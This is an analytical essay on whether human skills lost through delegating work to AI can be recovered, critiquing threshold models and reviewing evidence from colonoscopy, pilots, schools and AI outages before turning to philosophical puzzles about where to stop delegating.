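A good fit could support the estimates of learning and forgetting, but it can't show that a threshold exists, because the test used only the first equation. The researchers replaced D with the share of people in each country who used the internet. Delegation then no longer responds to skill, so the loop that creates the threshold is missing. Huang and Vishnoi found that their model has only one stable outcome when delegation is fixed, and the same is true of the first equation here.

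The fit itself may be weaker than it looks. The researchers compared models using BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Their model scored 521, and a simple exponential decline with 16 parameters scored 547. Fifteen of those 16 parameters are starting levels, one for each country. The researchers' equation for dH/dt also needs a starting level for each country, but their count of three parameters includes none. Adding these fifteen would raise their model's BIC by about 69, to 590, which is worse than the exponential model's score.

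Internet use is also a poor proxy for delegating mathematics, and scores fell for other reasons too, including the pandemic. *The enrichment paradox* concedes that these data can't establish causation.

Other models in this field also reach dramatic results that go beyond what anybody has measured. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reviews one in which AI replaces the human effort that used to produce shared knowledge, until that knowledge collapses. The collapse depends on how strongly people cut back their effort in response to AI, which the model's creators did not measure. The model also assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, an assumption the review describes as increasingly hard to defend.

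### A threshold that AI passed in 2023

To apply their threshold, Park, Kim and Han needed a value of K for real AI systems. They divided each system's score by that of human experts on four tests: a general knowledge test, a programming test, and the US medical and bar exams. They counted any ratio above 1 as 1 and averaged the ratios.

| System | Date | Average K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 0.57 |
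| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.96 |

By this measure, AI passed the threshold in March 2023. A less generous reading of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers the model's average to 0.83, but that only moves the date to 2024. If both the threshold and the measure are right, human skill must already be collapsing, perhaps slowly.

The speed of the collapse depends on how long a time step lasts, and the paper's estimates of the forgetting rate imply very different lengths. The estimates are 0.02 per week for doctors who look for polyps with AI and 0.002 per month for airline pilots. To match the baseline of 0.03 per step, a step has to last about a week and a half for the doctors and 15 months for the pilots. The 45 months since March 2023 are then 130 steps at the doctors' rate, which means most of the collapse should be over, or three steps at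 the pilots' rate, which means it has hardly begun. Almost any level of human skill in 2026 would therefore be compatible with one of the two step lengths.

The measure is at least as doubtful as the threshold. The general knowledge test has four options per question, so a program that guesses at random would get a K of 0.28. Park, Kim and Han call their values upper bounds, because exam scores may overstate what a system can do at work. A deeper problem is that the equations subtract H from K, which makes sense only if a step of 0.1 means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has such a scale for AI. A benchmark can exaggerate some differences in ability and understate others, so a threshold of 0.85 on one set of tests could be 0.6 or 0.97 on another.

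### How long would relearning take?

According to *The enrichment paradox*, a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The argument is that people with almost no skill have almost nothing to build on. Anyone can check this by setting D to zero, which leaves

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

Starting from no skill at all, the time to reach a skill of H is

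t = ln[(H + ε)/(ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε)).

For H = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is ln(102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α. At the baseline learning rate, people would regain half of full skill in 92 steps. The paper instead gives a time scale of 1/(αε), which is 100/α, or 2,000 steps at the baseline rate. That would be the time to reach full skill if people kept learning at their slow initial rate, but in the equation they learn faster as they gain skill, because existing skill makes further learning easier.

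The shorter figure is consistent with another part of the same paper, which reports a recovery time of 77.8 steps. The equation gives almost exactly this time for a society that starts at 1% of full skill and relearns half. Under full delegation, skill falls from 100% to 1% in about 154 steps, so a society that took ten years to lose its skill this way could regain half of it in about five.

The result doesn't depend much on ε either. If it were a hundred times smaller, relearning would take only twice as long.

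The school data give a learning rate of 0.013 per year, but this estimate probably measures how slowly a country's average score changes rather than how fast people learn. At that rate, people starting from nothing would need about 350 years to reach half of full skill, which seems to support the claim about centuries. But every child starts school with almost no mathematics, and most reach a reasonable level in about ten years.

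In this model, lost skills are hard to recover because people keep delegating, and they could relearn fairly quickly if they stopped. The same is true of Huang and Vishnoi's model, where a learner who never delegates approaches full skill from any starting level above zero. But in both models people decide how much to delegate by comparing their own work with the AI's, and someone with few skills will always find the AI's work better.

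A short break from AI would not be enough. If an AI with K = 0.9 returned after 92 steps, people would have regained only half their skill and would begin to delegate again. To avoid this, they would need a skill comfortably above 0.9, and reaching 0.95 takes about 150 steps. A partial limit on AI use is easier to imagine than a long break, but it helps less. In the simulations with K = 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two fifths raised it to 0.53.

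The insurer's managers would therefore have to ask whether they could afford to keep the AI system away from some claims for years while their competitors went on using it. Kulveit and his co-authors think that competition would make this very hard. The equations also leave out teachers, handbooks and old case files, and if those were lost, α itself could fall. Relearning could then take as long as the paper warns, but for a reason that isn't in its model.

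### Thresholds described in words

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is about public institutions rather than individual skill. It proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which an institution can no longer rebuild its human expertise through normal processes. Rebuilding would still be physically possible, but it would cost so much more than using the AI that no institution would choose to do it. This point of no return therefore depends on cost, and the paper accepts that it would move as AI improves and institutions delegate more.

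The paper also offers an equation for human capacity C from one year to the next. With its baseline numbers, it is

C(t + 1) = C(t) × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U),

where U is 1 if the institution left its capacity unused that year and 0 if it didn't. At full delegation and without use, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, so 6% is left after fifteen years and 2% after twenty.

Nothing in this equation can make capacity grow, so if delegation continues at any steady level, capacity will eventually fall below any chosen threshold. The paper tries slow, medium and fast rates of decline, which give crossings after 40–50, 15–20 and 8–12 years, and concludes that the threshold's existence is robust. But the equation would give a crossing at any rate of decline.

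Its historical evidence has a similar weakness. By the paper's count, US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. This doesn't show that Congress was unable to restore the money. The proposal's explanation of why people keep delegating is more useful, because under the equations for individual skill, continued delegation is the real obstacle to recovery.

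Some AI risk researchers use the term "disempowerment spiral" for a threat that weakens people's ability to respond to it. In a city with a growing crime syndicate, for example, witnesses stop talking and police officers take bribes, so the syndicate grows faster. To respond, people have to understand the problem, agree on what to do and be able to do it, and a spiral can damage any of these abilities. On this account, the critical threshold typically comes well before people have lost all their power.

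In the equations of *The enrichment paradox*, when K = 0.85, a society that starts with a skill of 0.8 and a tenth of its work delegated will collapse unless somebody intervenes. Its skill first rises to about 0.83, because people are still learning from the nine tenths of the work they do themselves. After roughly twenty steps, skill is back at 0.8, but people already delegate more than half of their work. A yearly test of skill would have shown an improvement and then a return to normal.

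### Would the usual warning signals work?

Park, Kim and Han suggest monitoring measures of human skill for critical slowing down. But their own explanation of the threshold involves tipping by chance, and the usual signals may give no warning of that.

The equations also point to delegation as the variable to monitor. Near the full-skill state, delegation recovers from a small disturbance at a rate of γ(1 − K), which falls from 0.15 at K = 0.7 to 0.025 at K = 0.95. Skill recovers at a rate of about α, or 0.05, however good the AI is, so a monitor who tested people's skill would notice the slowdown only indirectly, through the effect of delegation on skill.

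The monitor would get different advice from other models. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), the state in which people keep a high capacity to adapt disappears at a critical intensity of AI use, much as the clear state of Martin's lake disappears at a critical inflow. Capacity itself should then recover more slowly from disturbances as use approaches that intensity. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, separate reasoning ability from accumulated knowledge and allow AI to improve or damage both. They find the same type of tipping point, but only for some parameter values. Together, these models track skill at a task, capacity to adapt, reasoning, knowledge and institutional strength. Nobody has shown which of these to measure, and Lohmann's catch-22 applies because the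 monitor needs to know which model is right before she can interpret the signal.

Critical slowing down requires a driver that barely changes while the system recovers from a disturbance, but here the driver, AI capability, is also changing very fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures capability by the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. If the pace held for the five years it takes the insurer to train an assessor, the length would double almost 17 times.

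The pace of AI progress is better established than the level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That uncertainty makes a critical level of capability hard to locate. If the danger comes from the speed of change, as it did for O'Keeffe and Wieczorek's grazing animals, the doubling time matters more.

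Finally, there is only one human society, so there is no untreated control like Paul Lake. Occupations and countries could be compared as separate cases, much as a government can compare a thousand lakes, but they all use similar AI systems from a few companies and get each improvement at about the same time. A signal that appeared in all of them at once might therefore come from a new model release rather than from lost resilience.

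### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and expect it to spread slowly. They think a more capable model changes little by itself, because companies first have to build products around it, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work, a process that took decades with electricity. Slow adoption would give people time to notice problems and adjust.

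If they are right, K and its doubling time are the wrong things to watch, because human skill depends on what people delegate. Some evidence supports such a gap between tests and work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the forecast length was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

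People might also move to other work and become good at that. Park, Kim and Han tested this in a version of their model with two skills, where people spend the time they save on the first skill practising the second. Total skill ended up slightly higher than before, but only while AI was good at one skill and poor at the other, and both skills collapsed once AI was good at both. This is a fair objection to the hope that people can always move to other work, though the model doesn't let them invent new kinds of work, which people have often done.

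Slow adoption by itself doesn't remove the threshold in these equations. Delegation keeps growing as long as H is below K + D. Cutting both δ and γ, the sensitivity of adoption to AI's advantage, to a tenth of their values delays the collapse but doesn't change that condition. When Park, Kim and Han varied γ from 0.01 to 0.50, the threshold stayed between 0.875 and 0.905.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the equations leave out everything people might do with the extra time, such as changing how they train or refusing to delegate some tasks. Jedlička's main complaint about other accounts of gradual decline was that they made the same omission. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a good reason to doubt that a collapse began in March 2023, but a weaker reason to expect people to use the time well. If offices take thirty years to hand over most of their work to AI, most of the people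 who learned to do that work without it will retire during that time.

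## Testing whether reliance on AI can still be undone

The models of human dependence on AI differ on what to monitor, and the usual warning signals may never appear. Taking AI away for a while is a more direct way to find out whether people could still do without it. Veraart's team did something similar when they flushed out a few per cent of their microbes and timed the regrowth. A withdrawal test measures how far performance falls without AI, how long people take to return to an agreed standard, and how much that costs.

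The drop in performance on the first day without AI is the easiest change to measure, but it doesn't show that people have lost a skill. A carpenter without her power saw works more slowly even if she saws by hand as well as ever. To find out whether people have lost a skill, a tester has to compare their unaided work with what they could do before the AI arrived, or with the work of people who never used it. The tester also has to withhold the AI long enough for people to recover before judging whether they can regain the skill.

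### Passing every test and still running out of money

A single test gives one estimate of what Martin called the cost of restoration, and repeated tests give a trend. The numbers in this example are invented. The insurer's managers want to be able to go back to settling claims without the AI system, as fast and as accurately as in the year before they bought it. They would spend at most $15 million and wait at most 52 weeks to get there. Every spring they switch the system off for one team until the team reaches the old standard. They then estimate the cost for the whole department from what the team spent on overtime, retraining and outside help.

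| Test | Output in the first week, as a share of the old standard | Weeks to reach the old standard | Estimated cost for the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90% | 6 | $4.0 million |
| Year 2 | 85% | 8 | $5.0 million |
| Year 3 | 79% | 11 | $6.2 million |
| Year 4 | 72% | 15 | $7.8 million |
| Year 5 | 64% | 20 | $9.8 million |

The company passes all five tests. Even in year 5 it would need only two thirds of its budget and less than half of the time allowed to go back. But the cost is growing by about 25% a year. At that rate it will reach $12.3 million in year 6 and $15.3 million in year 7, when the company can no longer afford to go back. The recovery time is growing even faster, but it started further from its 52-week limit and won't pass it until year 9. If the managers need two years to slow the trend, for instance by taking on trainees again, they have to start in year 5,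 even though the company has just passed that year's test comfortably.

The forecast depends on the shape of the trend. A straight line through the same five costs doesn't reach $15 million until year 9. The costs fit steady percentage growth better, but errors of about $400,000 in the estimates could hide the difference. A constant percentage error matters less. If every estimate is 20% too low, the company runs out of money one year earlier.

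This method works whether or not there is a tipping point, as long as the managers compare every result with the same starting condition.

### Doctors and pilots without their tools

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an expert's unaided work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the system switched on automatically for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience. The share of examinations in which they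 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Chance is an unlikely explanation (P = 0.0089), but the patients may have differed between the two periods in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Doctors who used the AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had managed without it. Perhaps the AI made up for only half of the lost skill, or perhaps fewer patients had adenomas in the second period.

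Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, a few weeks without AI might be enough to restore their performance. The study couldn't test this because the doctors kept using AI on the other days.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since added the missing phase. It followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Across 5,013 examinations in total, it recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

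| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up AI than before they had it. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but the improvement almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between individual doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been an effect that fades once the AI is gone.

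This is the closest any of these studies comes to a full withdrawal test, and the result is reassuring, though it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after they stopped using AI. The less experienced doctors were also still learning during the 17 months or so between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The trial reports only one average for the whole final phase, so readers can't tell whether the doctors struggled for the first few weeks and then recovered.

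In 2014, Casner and colleagues ran a similar test on airline pilots, using simulators to check tasks the pilots had once mastered. According to *The enrichment paradox*, the pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill, but 38–44% failed basic tests of situational awareness, such as keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. The paper treats a 38% failure rate as roughly a 38% loss of skill. That doesn't follow, because a small decline can make many people fail if they had only just been above the pass mark. The failure rate also doesn't show how much practice the pilots would have needed to pass again.

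A test needs to measure both kinds of skill. The insurer's assessors might still process a burst-pipe claim as quickly as ever but no longer notice a fraudulent one, and a test that measured only speed would miss this.

### Exams as repeated tests

Schools regularly make students work without AI, so they have better data than most employers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that gave high school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice and then took it away. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and four sessions of 90 minutes. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a program that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version that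 had instructions designed to protect learning.

Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the protective one. Without AI, however, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The protective version largely removed this harm. How people use an AI system can therefore matter as much as whether they use it, and a company's test results may no longer apply after it changes the system's design.

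The students took the unaided test in the same session as the practice, so the experiment measured how much new material they learned. It couldn't show whether they would lose an old skill or how soon they could catch up. *The enrichment paradox* cites the experiment as evidence of "persistent deficits", but a test at the end of a lesson can't show that deficits persist.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) comes closer to the insurer's yearly tests. The study followed 26,811 secondary school students in a Chinese county for up to 30 months, with monthly closed-book exams, and compared students who began using AI with students who never did. After six months of use, homework scores were 18% higher and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but exam scores were 20% lower. The effect was small in the first month and then grew. On entrance exams,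 the full loss of 24% for high school and 18% for college appeared only after about two years. A single test soon after the students started using AI would have missed most of the damage.

About 80% of the AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they had probably let the AI do it. Users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little. There are also signs of adaptation, as the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. This looks like the balancing feedback that Jedlička expects, though it had removed only about a third of the loss.

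These are very large effects, and students chose for themselves whether and when to start using AI. If some of them started because they were losing interest in school, their marks would have fallen anyway. The students also kept using AI between exams, so this study, like the others, doesn't measure how quickly they would recover without it.

Recovery from reliance on AI may be slow. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People who had received AI help did worse once they had to work alone, and they were more likely to give up. Relearning a skill takes persistence, so they may need longer to recover than their first test scores suggest.

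### Outages and a ban

When an AI service fails, the outage is an unplanned test of how its users cope without it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of such failures in 2025 and 2026, including 709 that affected software developers and lasted one to 24 hours. Wu compared them with the activity of traders who run automated programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see both new programs and trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders who released a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% one day later, 66% after two days and 123% after three. Programs that were already running traded as usual.

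The rebound could be due to chance. If it was real, the traders probably waited for the AI to come back and then finished their programs. An outage of a few hours is too short to show whether they could have written the code themselves, because waiting is easier. Some may have switched to another company's model, and the blockchain doesn't record such switches. If so, the outage tested those traders' reliance on one supplier rather than on AI.

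Not everyone slows down in an AI outage. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and others in which customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. They seem to have learned better routines from the assistant.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 lasted longer than a typical outage. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of their work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), citing work by Kreitmeir and Raschky on the ban, reports that less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had been available for only about five months, so few people could have lost much skill or rearranged their work around it. Although the result is a useful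 baseline for 2023, it is a poor basis for predicting the effects of a ban today.

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without language models and keep a diary. The users postponed or dropped some tasks, accepted lower quality in others, and often underestimated how long work would take. Some turned to other people and found them more helpful than the AI. One junior programmer felt like "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The study didn't measure performance, and four days is hardly enough time to see a recovery. But the diaries suggest that a larger test should also record the tasks people quietly drop, which a company would miss if it counted only finished work.

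### Signs in audits and change records

Between tests, a company can check whether its staff still oversee the AI system properly. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method that engineers developed for safety-critical industries. It treats an organisation as a control system, in which a controller acts on a process to keep it within safe limits and relies on sensors for information about it. A controller can lose control even if every part works as designed, for example because information arrives too late. Barrett and colleagues also include gradual degradation of the controls as a way to lose control, and they discuss passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

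At the insurer, an auditor could look at how many of the system's decisions the assessors check, how long they spend on each and how often they overrule the system. Suppose they overruled 4% of decisions two years ago and overrule 0.5% now. The system may have improved, or the assessors may have stopped reading the claims. The auditor can find out by secretly giving them old claims with known errors. If the assessors used to catch nine out of ten of these errors and now catch five, their oversight has got worse.

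The company's records of changes to the AI system might also show that changes now go through without review by anyone who could reject them, or that nobody updated the manual procedure after any of the last three changes. An auditor should be careful with the word "reversible" in these records, because it may mean only that engineers can restore last month's version of the system within an hour. That doesn't show whether the department could work without the system.

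Audits cost less than withdrawal tests, and a company can run them all year. But they test whether people can supervise the AI, which is a different skill from doing the work themselves. Barrett and colleagues have so far applied their method only to a simple control system. They leave systems with no single controller to future work, and a whole society is such a system.

### When everyone has to switch back at once

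The insurer's test team can switch back more easily than the whole department could. It can borrow experienced assessors from other teams while the AI still handles everyone else's claims. If the whole department had to switch back, the teams would compete for the same few trainers. If this doubles the cost of switching back, the company in the invented example crossed its point of no return in year 4, when the true cost was $15.6 million, even though it passed its tests that year and the next.

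A whole economy would face the same problem on a larger scale. If all insurers needed assessors in the same year, none of them could hire from a competitor, and hospitals and banks would need trainers too. Thousands of successful tests in separate companies wouldn't show that all those companies could stop relying on AI at the same time. Regulators could get a better estimate by testing linked organisations together, such as all the insurers, garages and repair firms in one town, although the town could still get help from elsewhere.

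People who depend most on AI are likely to avoid the tests. METR (2026) ran into this problem in a study that required software developers to do some tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One of the diary-keepers in South Korea said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. A tester who relies on volunteers, or lets people choose their own tasks, will therefore underestimate how dependent people are.

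Withdrawing AI for a test can also do harm. A hospital that switches off its AI may miss growths the AI would have found. Testing with simulators or old insurance claims avoids this, but people may try harder in an exercise than in an ordinary week. The tests also take longer as dependence grows. In the invented example, the team needed six weeks to recover in year 1 and 20 weeks in year 5, so managers would be more tempted to cut the later test short, even though they would need its result more.

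On the other hand, a test gives people practice. In simulations from *The enrichment paradox*, periodic AI failures left people with 2.7 times as much skill. The managers could therefore slow the decline a little by testing for it, as long as they test a different team each year. A team that takes every test will keep skills that the rest of the department is losing, so its results will overstate how much skill the department still has.

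## Deciding where to stop when no threshold can be seen

The insurer's managers could test their staff every spring and still not know which handover of work to the AI system would be one too many. Each handover saves money, and none looks decisive. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described this kind of choice in a story about a man he called the self-torturer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the self-torturer, who wears an electric device with settings from 0 to 1,000. At 0 no current flows, and the highest settings are excruciating, but he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may try all the settings before returning to his own and deciding whether to move up by one. Each time he moves up, he receives $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

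Every week the offer looks good, because he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. If he keeps accepting for 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it but the first to the last, so his preferences form a loop and he can't rank the settings from best to worst.

The self-torturer knows all this from the start, and nobody is competing with him. *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005), by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, argues that even a fully united community could ruin its environment, although people usually blame pollution on conflicts of interest. The community might value both its health and luxuries whose production causes cancer, and one more month of luxury never makes a significant difference to anyone's health. Kulveit and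 his co-authors put much of the blame for gradual disempowerment on competition. If Andreou is right, ending the competition might not be enough to stop disempowerment.

### Fixed plans and vague projects

Quinn answered that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and then stick to it. Suppose he chooses setting 25. When he gets there, 26 looks better than 25, just as 25 looked better than 24, so he needs a reason to stick to his plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman suggested that he ask himself what would happen if he abandoned the plan. He would probably continue to the highest setting and regret it.

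Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that he might stop at 26 instead. He would then be richer than planned, with pain he can't distinguish from what he had planned for, and it is hard to say what he did wrong. They also see no reason for a rational person who passes 25 to expect to go on to the top, since the top is plainly unacceptable.

Tenenbaum and Raffman base their own answer on ordinary long projects, such as writing a book. No single afternoon of work is necessary to finish the book, and on many afternoons the writer would rather read the newspaper. But if she always did what she preferred, she would never finish. On their view, the project requires her to work often enough overall, but only permits her to work at any given moment. The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living without much pain. He is rational if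 he stops at a point where both have gone acceptably well. If he goes too far, his conduct as a whole is irrational, even if no single turn of the dial was.

This also explains why a one-off offer is different. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a man with chronic back pain who is offered $100,000 to accept one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He may take the money even if he is already in as much pain as a self-torturer should ever accept, because no further offers will follow.

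Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that vague projects can't justify a new theory of rational choice if they merely produce more sorites paradoxes. The insurer's managers would have the more practical complaint that "stop early enough" doesn't tell them when to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman think people manage this all the time, as when they stop browsing the web with enough time left to finish a memo. But someone with a memo to write can look at the clock and has written memos before. The managers have no experience of losing the ability to go back and can't see how close they are to losing it, so a plan fixed in advance is more useful to them.

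Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, doubts that even the self-torturer could make a wise plan at the start, because he doesn't yet know what it is like to live with the pain or the money. Budolfson advises him to continue until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop. Budolfson illustrates this with a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. The player gains $10,000 each day before that number comes up and loses $100 each day from then on, so it makes sense to play until the first loss.

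That advice works when the loss from going slightly too far is small and the player finds out at once. It would be ruinous if the first loss were $5 million and the player didn't hear of it for ten years, which is closer to the situation with a hidden point of no return.

### Can one step make no difference?

The puzzle depends on the claim that each step does no harm, which defenders of standard choice theory deny. As Budolfson explains their view, another $10,000 is worth less to the self-torturer the richer he gets, while each increase in current adds to his pain. At some setting, the pain added by the next step must therefore outweigh the benefit of the money. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of a pollution tax.

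He can't feel the added pain on any given day, but repeated trials might reveal it. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in which he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. He might call one setting "moderately painful" in 3.7% of the trials and the next setting in 4%, and call both "slightly painful" the rest of the time. His descriptions of the lowest and highest settings differ completely, so the percentages must change somewhere in between. He would have to describe each setting roughly 65,000 times to have a good chance of detecting a difference this small.

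Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe it on other occasions. This is a fair point about pain, but it is weak when applied to the insurer. Its managers care whether the company can go back, so a small loss of that ability matters even if nobody notices it.

With a hidden threshold, a step can be dangerous even though it will almost certainly do nothing. Suppose that the insurer sorts its claims into 100 kinds and hands them to the AI system one kind at a time. One of these handovers will end its ability to go back, and the managers have no idea which. The first then has a 1% chance of being the decisive one. If they learn after each handover that it was safe, the chance for the next one rises. At step n it is

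1/(101 − n).

After 50 safe handovers, the risk that the next one is decisive is 2%. After 90 it is 10%, and after 99 the last handover is certain to be decisive. A long run of safe handovers is therefore a reason for more caution, although managers might easily find it reassuring.

This conclusion assumes that there is definitely a threshold among the 100 steps and that the managers would notice if they crossed it. If they start out thinking it equally likely that there is no threshold, the risk per step rises only from 0.5% to about 1%. If crossing gives no sign, they learn nothing from 50 uneventful handovers. The next handover still has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, and there is a 50% chance that an earlier one already did.

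Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses the same problem for many people who each take one step. In one example, villagers fish a small lake for food. Taking one extra fish doesn't affect whether the population can reproduce, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the population crashes. In another, a shopper buys a chicken and reasons that the shop would have ordered the same number anyway. Kagan argues that, despite appearances, at least some of these individual acts make a difference. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) summarises the calculation. If one purchase in N triggers an order for N more chickens, the expected effect of each purchase is 1/N × N, or one chicken.

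*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) disputes this reply. One difficulty, as *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) recounts, is that supply chains contain buffers. A shopper who knows that the shop throws away unsold chickens every week can be fairly sure that her purchase won't trigger an order, so her chance is well below 1/N. Similarly, if the insurer has forty assessors and knows that it needs fourteen, the first retirement has no chance of being decisive. It is reasonable to assume equal chances only without such information.

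Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that some collective harms have no triggering step at all. Smoke that slowly darkens the sky, one of Kagan's own examples, could be such a case. "Gloomy" is vague, and there may be no particle that makes the sky look gloomier than it did before. Without a trigger, the calculation can't count a small chance of causing a large effect. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) answers that such cases are always misdescribed. Either many contributions each do a very small amount of harm, or a few do a lot, and the expected harm is much the same in both cases.

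Nefsky's objection is strongest when the harm consists in how something looks or feels. It is weaker for reversibility, because people can measure the cost of going back. If 100 handovers raise that cost from $10 million to $20 million, each adds $100,000 on average. That is a real difference, even if nobody can say after which handover going back stopped being "feasible".

### Why an arbitrary line can still be a good one

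Suppose the insurer would lose $2 million if it could no longer go back, and that it wouldn't notice when this happened. If each handover has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, its expected cost is $20,000. The managers start with the claims on which the AI system saves most. The first handover saves $30,000, and each later one saves $300 less than the one before. The 34th saves $20,100, but the 35th saves $19,800, which is less than its expected cost, so the best place to stop is after the 34th.

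| Handovers | Total savings | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $769,500 | $600,000 | $169,500 |
| 34 | $851,700 | $680,000 | $171,700 |
| 38 | $929,100 | $760,000 | $169,100 |
| 50 | $1,132,500 | $1,000,000 | $132,500 |
| 68 | $1,356,600 | $1,360,000 | −$3,400 |
| 100 | $1,515,000 | $2,000,000 | −$485,000 |

Stopping at 30 or 38 instead of 34 costs less than 2% of the best result, so the managers could pick a number in that range that is easy to remember. Having no line at all would cost them a great deal. Estimating the loss correctly also matters much more than choosing the exact number. If the loss were $2.5 million, the best place to stop would be 17, and stopping at 34 would bring in almost nothing.

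The calculation gives a stopping point in the middle only because the savings shrink. If each handover saved $25,000, the best number would be all 100, and if each saved $15,000, it would be zero. Tenenbaum and Raffman object to this kind of all-or-nothing result, using smoking as an example. If every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small risk of cancer, standard choice theory seems to allow only two policies, always smoking and never smoking. Yet smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting seems sensible.

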